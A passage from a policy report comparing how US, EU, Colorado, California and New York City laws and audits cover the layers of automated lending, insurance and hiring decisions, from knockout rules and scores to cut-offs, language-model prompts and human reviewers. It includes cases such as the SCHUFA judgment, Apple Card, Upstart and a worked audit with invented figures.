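Even so, examiners learn from a questionnaire only how a system worked when the insurer answered it. An insurer could report its review cut-off in March and raise it in June.

#### Colorado's test of where data comes from

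Colorado passed a law in 2021 on insurers' use of outside consumer data, such as credit scores, shopping habits and education, and of the algorithms and predictive models that use such data. Life insurers have had to follow detailed governance rules from the state's insurance division since November 2023, and the division extended the rules to private car and health insurers in October 2025. Companies must keep an inventory of the data, algorithms and models, record their versions, and test for unfair discrimination.

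The law defines an algorithm broadly enough to include a computational process that nobody trained, but its reach depends on the data the process uses. Suppose a car insurer refuses anyone with a credit score below 600 and anyone with three accidents in the insurer's own records. Colorado's regulation covers the first rule because it uses outside consumer data, but not the second, which uses only the insurer's records, even though both are the same kind of rule in the same table.

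That limit makes sense for a law aimed at discrimination through purchased data, but it is poorly suited to the failures in medical review. A score built from a doctor's request and the insurer's past decisions may use no outside consumer data, and a limit on the number of pages a fax machine will accept uses none.

#### Medicare Advantage and the individual patient

The federal rules for Medicare Advantage apply most directly to the disputes over nH Predict, because they govern the coverage decision itself. In a 2023 rule that applied to coverage from January 2024, CMS required these private plans to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. Plans may write their own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and they must publish those criteria and base them on current evidence. A doctor or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review any denial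 based on medical necessity before the plan issues it.

Written guidelines are therefore clearly covered. An outdated cancer guideline like the one CMS found at EviCore in 2018 would have to meet the test of current evidence. A hidden condition in a prompt would also be a problem. If an insurer told a language model to recommend denial for any patient who could walk 50 feet, and that condition was in neither Medicare's criteria nor the plan's published criteria, the plan would be applying an unpublished rule.

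In answers to plans' questions in February 2024, CMS said that a plan may use algorithms to help with coverage decisions but must base each decision on the patient's own circumstances, including medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. For example, a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long someone will need care after a hospital stay, but it may not end the care based on that prediction alone.

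This bars the simplest misuse of a forecast but does not clearly bar a target for average length of stay. A case manager under pressure to meet such a target could refer patients to a physician earlier, and the physician could write an individual reason for each denial. Every file might comply even though the target affected how many patients lost coverage. To find that effect, CMS would have to compare referral dates and denials before and after the insurer changed the target.

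The rule applies less directly to review cut-offs. Medicare Advantage plans may send requests to a qualified reviewer, so sending a larger share is not in itself a violation. An auditor could check whether each denial was right without examining why the number of reviews had doubled. In 2025, CMS chose not to finalize a proposal for additional AI safeguards in these plans.

#### The European opinion

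The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors in the EU, published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. The opinion covers AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk. It therefore excludes systems that set prices or assess risk for individuals' life and health insurance, but it can cover software that handles claims or detects fraud.

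EIOPA addressed its opinion to supervisors and based it on existing insurance law. EIOPA asks them to look for measures proportionate to the risk, covering data, records, fairness, security, explanations and human oversight. Because the opinion covers the system in use, supervisors can review a prompt or a cut-off as well as the model. An insurer that let a language model recommend claim payments would have to explain and oversee the whole arrangement.

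Hand-written rules mostly fall outside EIOPA's coverage of AI, because EIOPA uses the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which EU lawmakers did not intend to cover software that only executes rules people wrote. General insurance law still applies to such software. Supervisors can ask about staff targets when they examine human oversight, because a reviewer whose employer penalizes them for disagreeing with a forecast is not overseeing it in any useful sense. But supervisors would have to think of asking, and the target may be in a personnel file that nobody has connected with the AI system.

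## Which layers discrimination, data-protection and AI laws cover

A refused applicant can have legal rights even if a bank supervisor leaves a fault alone because it doesn't threaten the bank. Some of those rights come from laws that cover the decision however it was made. A lender can break the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act with a formula, a business rule or an employee's hunch. By contrast, the EU's AI Act and Colorado's new law on automated decisions apply only if the lender uses certain kinds of software.

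### US credit discrimination law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating in "any aspect of a credit transaction" because of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has exercised certain consumer rights. This prohibition covers every layer of a decision system. A lender would break the law by using a knockout rule that rejects divorced people, a score that includes religion as a variable, a stricter cut-off for women or a prompt that tells a language model to distrust income from public assistance.

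Practices that are neutral on their face, such as a ceiling on obligations, are harder cases. From 1977, Regulation B referred to an "effects test", under which such a practice could be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule from April that took effect on July 21, removed the test and added a statement that the Act does not provide for it.

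The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under employment and housing laws that refer to the consequences of an action, and the bureau's main argument is that the credit law has no such language. The bureau also worries that lenders afraid of liability will consider race when they write their policies, or will drop cheaper methods whose effects they can't predict. Opponents reply that the credit law's wording is close enough to that of the other laws, and they cite its legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report that left courts and agencies free to look at effects. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and many critics argued that the disparate impact test matters more as lenders adopt AI. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit law allows disparate impact claims.

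Under the new rule, a neutral criterion is still illegal if a lender designed or applied it as a proxy for a protected characteristic, intending to help or harm people with that characteristic. Suppose two banks refuse every applicant from the same ten postal codes. One chose the codes to avoid Black borrowers, and the other because of heavy losses after a factory closed. On the CFPB's reading, only the first bank has broken the law. Their decision logs would look identical, so an investigator would need the emails or minutes from when each bank wrote its list.

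With a learned model, there may be no such emails. If the fitting procedure gives weight to a variable that predicts default and also correlates with race, the gap can arise without anyone intending it. Prompts raise a similar problem. The mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues found gaps under an ordinary prompt, but the input included each neighborhood's minority share, and a lender that included that field would struggle to argue that it was neutral.

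In its revised commentary, the CFPB describes credit scoring systems as generally objective but sees a possible problem where a lender combines a score with individual discretion. Overrides therefore remain an obvious target for federal examiners. By spring 2026, the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

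Courts could still overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C., in May, but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments run until January 12, 2027. It says the loser will probably appeal and the Supreme Court may well side with the bureau. Rouzer describes a separate suit, which the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed in Massachusetts in October.

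#### Where disparate impact survives

The CFPB's rule changes only one law. Disparate impact still applies under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules.

Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025) explain in *Disparate Impact Lives* that state attorneys general can also enforce their states' own laws on discrimination and unfair practices, and can bring cases under some federal laws, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Massachusetts relied on both kinds of law against Earnest. Since July 2026, a state that brought a disparate impact case under the federal Act alone would have to persuade a court that the CFPB had misread the Act. A claim under the state's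 own law would not require that argument.

As a result, an applicant's rights can depend more on where she lives and what type of loan she wants than on which layer led to the refusal. Carol Dietz applied for an unsecured loan, so the Fair Housing Act would probably not help her. If a neutral rule had excluded her and many others of her national origin, she would need a state law that covers discriminatory effects.

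### What a US lender has to explain

The CFPB left the duty to explain refusals in place. The table shows how the bureau's official commentary applies to each layer that might cause a refusal. The entry for a language model is an interpretation, because the commentary covers only scores, automatic denials and human judgment.

| Cause of the refusal | What the notice must include | What the lender can leave out |
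|---|---|---|
| Knockout rule | The specific factor that triggered it | The threshold |
| Score | The main factors actually scored | The weights, and why a factor counted against the applicant |
| Cut-off | The main scored factors, as above | The cut-off, and whether it has changed |
| Language model under a prompt | The main factors actually considered | The wording of the prompt |
| Reviewer | The main factors the reviewer actually considered | How the reviewer balanced them |

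The cut-off is the least visible layer. Under Regulation B, as quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a post on a bankers' forum, a lender can't satisfy the duty by writing that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. That rule is meant to give people useful reasons, and it usually does. But if Dietz's bank lowers its decline cut-off to 5.8 percent and refuses her automatically, her letter will list something like her card balance instead of the new cut-off, even though her balance was the same the day before, when the bank would have sent her file to a reviewer.

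Lenders also have some choice over which scored factors to list. The CFPB lets them compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either applicants who narrowly passed or all applicants. These invented figures show that the main reason can depend on which average the lender uses.

| Factor | Dietz's points | Average, people who just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
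| Card balance | 22 | 34 (12 more) | 36 (14 more) |
| Time since last missed payment | 30 | 38 (8 more) | 48 (18 more) |

The first method ranks her card balance as the leading reason, and the second ranks the missed payment first. A lender can avoid most of this problem by giving both reasons. The CFPB does not set a fixed number of reasons but advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

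A notice can also describe the decision process accurately while being wrong about the person. The taxi driver's bank recorded his income as zero because a language model couldn't read his photographs. A letter giving "income" as the reason would correctly describe the bank's decision, since that is the factor the rule considered. It wouldn't mention the photographs, although he might guess that something had gone wrong. The bank could instead have treated his file as incomplete and asked for better copies. Under the commentary, it may refuse someone for missing information only if the information it has is not enough for a decision.

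Accurate notices are harder to write when a language model makes the recommendation, because the reasons it generates may not be the ones that led to that recommendation. To be reasonably sure that they are, a lender would need to test, for each reason, whether the recommendation would change without it.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the use of personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm can make such a decision only if a contract requires it, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

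Article 22 is not limited to AI. The GDPR's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision it covers, without specifying how the software reaches that decision. If Dietz's bank were in Germany, it would need one of the three legal grounds for every knockout rule that refused people without review.

#### When a score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her her score and a broad outline of its methods but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

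The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that a credit bureau's automated score is itself an Article 22 decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant a loan. The German court had found that an inadequate score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

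The CJEU was worried about a gap between the credit bureau and the lender. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to explain its score, and the lender generally lacks the information to explain it. Consumers and lenders were in a similar position when Equifax's server used the wrong date.

The test depends on what lenders do with a score, so the same score can be a decision at one bank and not at another. Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 applications with a low score from the same bureau. The first refuses 980, almost all automatically, so it clearly draws strongly on the score. The second has staff read every file and refuses 600, so it may not. The court set no percentage. A lender that starts sending a wider range of scores to staff for review can therefore change the legal status of the bureau's formula, and the bureau might not know.

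#### What the firm has to explain

Someone subject to an Article 22 decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The CJEU held that this meant the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be.

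For Dietz, such an explanation might be that if her card balance had been $3,000 instead of $6,000, her estimated risk would have been 4.8 percent and the bank would have approved her automatically. This is more useful than "card balance" alone, which would satisfy a US lender's duty, but it also reveals something about the cut-off. If a firm objects that an explanation would expose trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

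The best example for hand-written rules is an earlier fine. In May 2023 Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank, identified by the German press as DKB, €300,000 for failing to explain its automated refusal of a credit card. The customer had a high regular income and a good SCHUFA score, so he asked why the bank had refused him. It gave him general information about scoring but would not explain why it considered him a poor risk. According to the commissioner, the bank's algorithm used criteria and rules that the bank itself had defined. The bank accepted the fine. Because the violation was the failure to explain, the commissioner did not have to show that the software was AI or that its refusal was wrong.

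#### When a person is involved

Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by automated means, which is a large limitation. Dietz would have no claim under it against her bank, because a reviewer read her file before refusing her. The EU's data protection authorities have long advised that a firm can't avoid the article by adding a token reviewer. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. An insurer in the EU whose doctors each signed one denial a second, as plaintiffs allege Cigna's did, would have trouble arguing that a person had made the decisions.

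Other parts of the GDPR still apply when someone reviews the file. Personal data must be accurate, for example, so the taxi driver could ask the bank to correct his recorded income of zero, whether or not a reviewer relied on it. This gives him a remedy for errors in the input data layer, however automated the decision was.

### The EU's AI Act

Coverage under the AI Act depends first on the kind of software used. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. EU lawmakers added in the Act's introductory text that the definition should not cover systems based on rules defined only by people. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how to apply the definition but are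 not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can give a final interpretation.

This is how the definition probably applies to the parts of Dietz's bank's pipeline, if it operated in the EU.

| Part | An AI system on its own? | Covered by the high-risk rules for credit? |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout rules | No | Only as part of a larger AI system |
| Logistic regression | Probably | Yes, if it is an AI system |
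| Cut-offs | No | As part of the system that uses the score |
| Language model, prompt and scaffold | Yes | Yes, if they help assess the applicant's creditworthiness |

The entry for knockout rules applies only if the rules are simple. The Commission excludes software that follows fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage, such as a database filter. But it includes expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists have written down. A table that refuses minors is a filter, but an engine that combines 400 rules to infer whether someone's income is stable might be an expert system, even though people wrote every rule. The Commission does not draw a precise line between the two.

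#### Is a logistic regression AI?

The entry for logistic regression is open to dispute because the Commission's guidelines exclude systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission adds that many years of established use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing. A bank could argue that this describes its scorecard, since lenders have used logistic regression for decades.

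The Commission's passage only weakly supports the argument that regression-based credit scoring falls outside the Act. Its examples are software that speeds up physics simulations and software that allocates satellite bandwidth, neither of which evaluates people. Elsewhere, the Commission classes software that learns from labeled examples as AI, including fraud detection trained on past transactions. A regression fitted to past loans learns in the same way. The Act also lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and that entry would lose much of its purpose if it excluded one of the most common ways to build a score. Still, a bank that wanted to avoid the Act's duties could cite the passage until a court rules.

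The European Commission also excludes systems that predict no better than a basic statistical rule, such as one that always forecasts last week's average temperature. A credit score that estimates each applicant's risk separately does more than such a rule.

#### Classifying the whole pipeline

When a system mixes rules and learned models, which parts are assessed depends largely on where the bank draws the system's boundary. The Commission's guidelines require an assessment of each system's architecture and functions but do not explain how to separate one system from the next. Dietz's bank could describe its whole pipeline as a single system for assessing credit. The knockout rules and cut-offs would then be included in the same risk assessment because the pipeline contains a learned model. Or the bank could describe the rules engine as separate software that runs first, and leave it out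 of the assessment.

The broader boundary fits the Act's purpose better, because the high-risk list is organized by use. Annex III includes AI systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. It also includes systems for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. The insurance entry does not cover software that insurers use to approve or refuse claims, so a European counterpart of EviCore's algorithm could fall outside it.

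Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The GDPR defines profiling to include automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation or reliability.

This makes the wording of a prompt legally important. If Dietz's bank had told its language model only to copy deposits into a table, it could plausibly have claimed the exemption. But in the prompt she encountered, the bank also told the model to flag dependence on one client and recommend a decision. That is an evaluation of her economic situation, so the bank would lose the exemption. A product manager could add such an instruction in one sentence and might not think to tell the legal department.

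#### Duties and dates

The Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and test for accuracy. A bank that builds its own system is both a provider and a user. If it had to count its knockout rules as part of the system, these duties would give it reason to test a new look-back period before using it to refuse anyone. The Act also lets people ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right can apply when a person made the final decision.

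Those duties are not yet in force for credit and insurance. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them. They will now start on December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Systems already in use when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether a new prompt or cut-off would count as a significant design change.

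Separate duties already apply to companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the language models that banks rent. These companies must document the model, give information to firms that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, they must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. These duties don't cover a bank's prompt. The provider doesn't know what the bank will write, and the bank doesn't become the model's provider by writing it, because a prompt leaves the model unchanged. If the resulting system assesses creditworthiness, the high-risk rules, which start in a year, will determine who is responsible for the prompt.

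The European Commission acknowledges that the EU AI Act imposes no duties for most AI systems. The Act's definition of an AI system matters to Dietz's bank mainly because credit is on the list of high-risk uses.

### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

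Colorado's new AI law covers automated technology used in "consequential decisions", including those on lending and insurance. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado rewrites its AI law before it takes effect* (2026) describes the technology as tools that process personal data and produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations and classifications. That description would cover a credit score and a language model's recommendation. It might also cover a knockout rule, if "decline" counts as a classification.

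Colorado dropped many of the duties that would have applied before any harm occurred. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the 2024 law would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and the new one doesn't. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the new law also drops impact assessments. Companies will instead have transparency and documentation duties, and consumers will have certain rights when a tool "materially influences" a decision.

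In California, by contrast, regulations that the state's privacy agency completed in September 2025 define automated decision-making technology as any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. This definition easily covers a knockout rule. From January 1, 2027, companies that use such technology for significant decisions must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out.

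Human involvement matters much more in California than in Colorado. The table shows its effect under each law discussed here that depends on automation or AI.

| Law | When human involvement takes a system out of scope |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | When a person makes a real decision and does not draw strongly on an automated score |
| EU AI Act | Not by itself. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems |
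| Colorado | Only if the tool no longer materially influences the decision |
| California | When a reviewer understands the output, analyzes it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision |

Dietz's reviewer, who overrode the language model, would probably meet California's standard. The bank would have a harder time in Colorado, because the score and the language model both arguably had a material influence on the decision despite the override. The score sent Dietz to review, and the language model flagged the client whose share of Dietz's income led to the refusal.

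California's test gives companies an incentive to employ capable reviewers and give them time, because doing so lets them avoid the rules. This might help applicants, but a company might instead hire people who meet the three conditions only on paper. Adding a reviewer is less likely to exempt a company under Colorado's test, but companies and courts will have to work out how much influence is material.

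California's rules also leave gaps in finance. Their list of significant decisions includes lending, but the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the main federal financial privacy law, so most of what a bank collects on a loan application is outside the rules. Insurance is not on the list.

California has a narrower law for health insurance, SB 1120, in force since January 2025. Only a physician or another qualified professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and an insurer's tool may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients. The law covers AI, algorithms and other software tools, so an insurer could not avoid it by replacing a learned model with a list of code pairs. If nH Predict's estimates worked as critics claim, the ban on relying only on group data would apply to them.

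### Breadth against early duties

Dietz's bank refused a man over an eleven-year-old default because an analyst had typed 240 months instead of 24 in the rule on past defaults. In the US, the bank would have to tell him that it refused him because of his history with the bank. He might accept this reason, because it is true. In the EU, he could ask how different data would have changed the result. An honest answer would be that the default would have had to be more than 20 years old, and anyone at the bank who knew the policy would see the mistake. Under the AI Act, the bank might have found the error before it refused anyone, but only if it had treated the rule as part of a high-risk system.

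Companies can't avoid decision laws by changing their technology. A bank that rewrites its scorecard as a table of rules still has to explain refusals and can't discriminate. Lawmakers also don't have to predict which methods will be common in five years. The US notice duty predates language models, but a bank that uses one to refuse people must still give the true reasons.

Enforcement of these laws often depends on a person who has already been harmed and suspects an error. Suppose a faulty rule refuses 40 people a month and one in 100 complains. On average, the bank refuses 100 people over two and a half months before it receives a complaint, and that complaint may not lead it to the rule. Disparate impact law partly overcomes this problem because investigators can look for patterns across many applicants, so removing it from Regulation B weakens oversight more than the few changed lines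 suggest.

Technology laws can require tests and records before a system refuses anyone. One company can then fix a fault for many lenders at once, which would have helped at Equifax. However, these laws lead to disputes over definitions, and their duties are expensive enough to give companies strong reasons to fight them. Colorado repealed its early duties before they took effect, and the EU delayed its own by 16 months. Neither the repeal nor the delay separates harmless software from rules that refuse people, though critics of both laws had a fair concern about burdening harmless software.

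Lawmakers could instead attach early duties to the decision, whatever method produces it. Any lender that refuses people automatically would have to test its refusals before launch and after each change, and keep enough records to repeat the test. The terms Earnest accepted come close to this for one company. A small lender with four knockout rules could comply in an afternoon by running a few hundred old applications through the rules and reading the files of the applicants who were refused.

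## What audits examine

Earnest's settlement requires tests of its models and knockout rules, but the tester must first decide whether to include applicants whom a rule rejected before a model scored them. The table shows the stage at which each of four audits began and what it left out. Two of the audits concern hiring, where software and staff screen job applicants much as a bank screens borrowers.

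| Audit | Who ordered it | Whose cases it included | What stayed outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Card | New York State's financial regulator | People in the state who applied before the first complaints | Whether credit records themselves put women at a disadvantage |
| Upstart | The company and two advocacy groups | Applicants who had passed a bank's eligibility rules | Those rules, apart from one brief check, and marketing |
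| New York City hiring tools | Employers, because a city law requires it | Candidates whom the tool scored or sorted | Every other step in hiring |
| Barcelona's employment agency | An audit firm, with outside funding | Job seekers in the agency's records | The software's matching method and most of what employers did |

### Apple Card

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap. Goldman Sachs made the credit decisions, and the entrepreneur accused it of sex discrimination by algorithm.

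For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), staff at the New York State Department of Financial Services read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. They used regression to compare women and men with equivalent credit characteristics, and found similar outcomes. Because this analysis tested the bank's actual decisions, it could have revealed a rule or cut-off that treated women worse as readily as a biased model.

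The complaints had other explanations. Many couples assumed that sharing money entitled them to equal terms, but spouses who share bank accounts can have very different credit records, for example if only one of them is named on the mortgage. Two product rules made matters worse. Apple Card didn't let customers add a spouse as an authorized user, which is how couples often share a credit card and involves no credit check, so each spouse had to apply alone. If authorized users had been allowed, the entrepreneur's wife could have used his account without any change to the model or the scores. Customers also had to wait six months before appealing their limit. After the publicity, Goldman Sachs reviewed the two wives' files, raised their limits to match their husbands' within days and dropped the waiting period.

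The regulator's comparison took credit records as given. If husbands are named on mortgages more often than wives, and a mortgage raises an applicant's limit, women would get lower limits on average, but a comparison of women and men with equivalent records would not show this gap. The regulator acknowledges that credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination even when lenders obey the law.

### Upstart's model

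Upstart's online platform uses machine learning to approve and price loans for partner banks. In 2020, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center objected that Upstart's use of education data could harm communities of color. The company agreed to let an outside law firm monitor it. The contract, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) published, based the tests on outcomes from Upstart's "underwriting model".

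Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), the second of the monitor's four reports, sets out how an application proceeds:

1. The partner banks' eligibility rules screen the applicant. They vary, but can cover permanent US residence, a minimum credit score and recent bankruptcies.
2. Upstart's model estimates the chances that the applicant will default or repay early.
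3. A pricing engine turns those estimates into an interest rate.
4. Upstart offers a loan if the rate is within the maximum set by a bank whose rules the applicant passed.

The monitor tested the last three steps. It excluded people rejected under every bank's rules, because the model had not assessed them. Some of them could have been refused for lacking permanent residence, under the kind of rule that Massachusetts challenged at Earnest.

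It did make one check on the rules, comparing the makeup of all applicants in the first quarter of 2021 with that of the eligible ones. It found "very similar percentages" for each protected group. This test is not very sensitive for small groups. If a group makes up 10 percent of applicants and 9.1 percent of eligible applicants, the figures look alike, but the group's pass rate is only about 90 percent of everyone else's. For loan approvals, the monitor would investigate a ratio below 90 percent.

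Among the applicants tested, Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90 percent of white applicants'. Relman Colfax (2022) found the same in later data. An advantage of the audit's narrow scope is that the firm could attribute this gap to Upstart's model and not the banks' criteria, since everyone in the data had already passed at least one bank's rules.

Upstart's monitor chose not to adjust for creditworthiness, because a lender may be able to replace even a legitimate criterion with a less discriminatory one. New York's regulator did adjust for it when it reviewed Apple Card. The two findings therefore can't be compared, and either might have been reversed under the other test.

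The monitor also did not test how the gap varied with the banks' maximum interest rates. It used the limits of one large partner, which had the highest maximum. In an invented example, a bank that lends at up to 35 percent approves 90 percent of one group and 84 percent of another, a ratio of 0.93. A second bank uses the same model and prices but lends only at up to 25 percent. It approves 60 percent of the first group and 48 percent of the second, a ratio of 0.80.

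The monitorship of Upstart ended in a dispute about its model. The monitor, Relman Colfax, had identified an alternative that would probably have narrowed the racial gap while performing within the margin of uncertainty around the existing model. Upstart replaced its model before the firm finished the analysis, and later rejected that margin as a standard because it thought the loss of accuracy would be too great. It adopted nearly all the other recommendations, according to the firm's final report (Relman Colfax, 2024). In the report, the firm also advises lenders to check marketing, credit policy and discretionary overrides as well as models, which is a wider review than the test it was hired to run.

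### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) defines the audit as a test of the tool, so the audit does not cover the employer's other rules or its interviewers.

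The definition of the tool also limits audits to processes "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence", as quoted in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). A hand-written rule that rejects everyone without a degree would probably not need an audit.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor does the same with the share of each group that scored above the median, regardless of the score the employer requires. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 0.92 for women. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 14 men and 6 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.43.

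Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected 116 of these audits for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). An employer can rely on data pooled from other companies, so its audit may include little or no data on its own hiring. Some auditors used scores from a random number generator. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8, but the law sets no minimum and doesn't require the employer to fix anything.

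#### Who decides whether the law applies

An employer needs an audit only if it relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. A company that weights a tool's score at 34 percent, an interview at 33 and a work sample at 33 therefore needs an audit. If the company moves one point from the score to the interview, it no longer needs one, although the tool is the same and hardly any candidate's result will change.

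Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may use no such tool and others may have decided that theirs is out of scope, which an outsider can't verify. Even the published audit of HackerRank's plagiarism detector treats it as a covered tool without determining whether it is one.

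Employers also have a reason to stay silent. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published gap could help someone bring a far more expensive discrimination case.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had surveyed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, Employsome reports. The agency had received only two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. That isn't surprising, since applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, as the Comptroller's newsletter points out (reposted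 by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city's enforcement agency now has more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner. Stricter enforcement may produce more audits, but they will still measure only the tool.

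### Barcelona's employment agency

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit with a much wider scope. Staff at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, turn an employer's vacancy into search terms, run them through a vendor's software and choose a shortlist from the results. The audit covered seven stages, using about 497,000 records of candidates considered for vacancies between 2017 and 2022.

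Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.43 percent of women and 9.45 percent of men, a ratio of 0.79. For full-time jobs the ratio was 0.76. The records also included nobody aged 55 or over, an age group that makes up 15.6 percent of the city's labor force. The agency may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

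The date of the audit also mattered, because an auditor who looked only at 2022 would have missed most of the problem. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates halved over the same period, which alone would have reduced the gap to about 3 points.

Galdón-Clavell heads Eticas, an audit firm that stands to gain if wider audits become more common. But the shortlisting figures come from the agency's own records, and they show why a single overall figure isn't enough.

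### How to run an end-to-end audit

The following example uses invented figures to show how an auditor could examine Carol Dietz's bank. The bank still has the mistyped rule that refuses people whose debts the bank wrote off in the past 240 months, instead of the past 24.

The auditor first collects all 10,000 of last year's applications, including incomplete ones, with their original documents. The auditor also needs the written credit policy as a standard separate from the software's current settings.

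Auditors next examine outcomes by group at each stage. The bank has everyone's date of birth, so age is easy to start with. Regulation B defines people aged 62 and over as elderly.

| Stage | Under 62 | 62 and over | Older group's pass rate ÷ younger group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 8,000 | 2,000 | |
| Pass the knockout rules | 7,200 (90%) | 1,500 (75%) | 0.83 |
| Avoid a decline on score | 6,120 (85%) | 1,350 (90%) | 1.06 |
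| Get approval, after any review | 5,814 (95%) | 1,269 (94%) | 0.99 |
| Approved, of all who applied | 72.7% | 63.5% | 0.87 |

The auditor needs the last row because stages that are acceptable individually can produce an unfair result together. Every ratio here, including the overall one, is above 0.8, but the knockout rules stand out.

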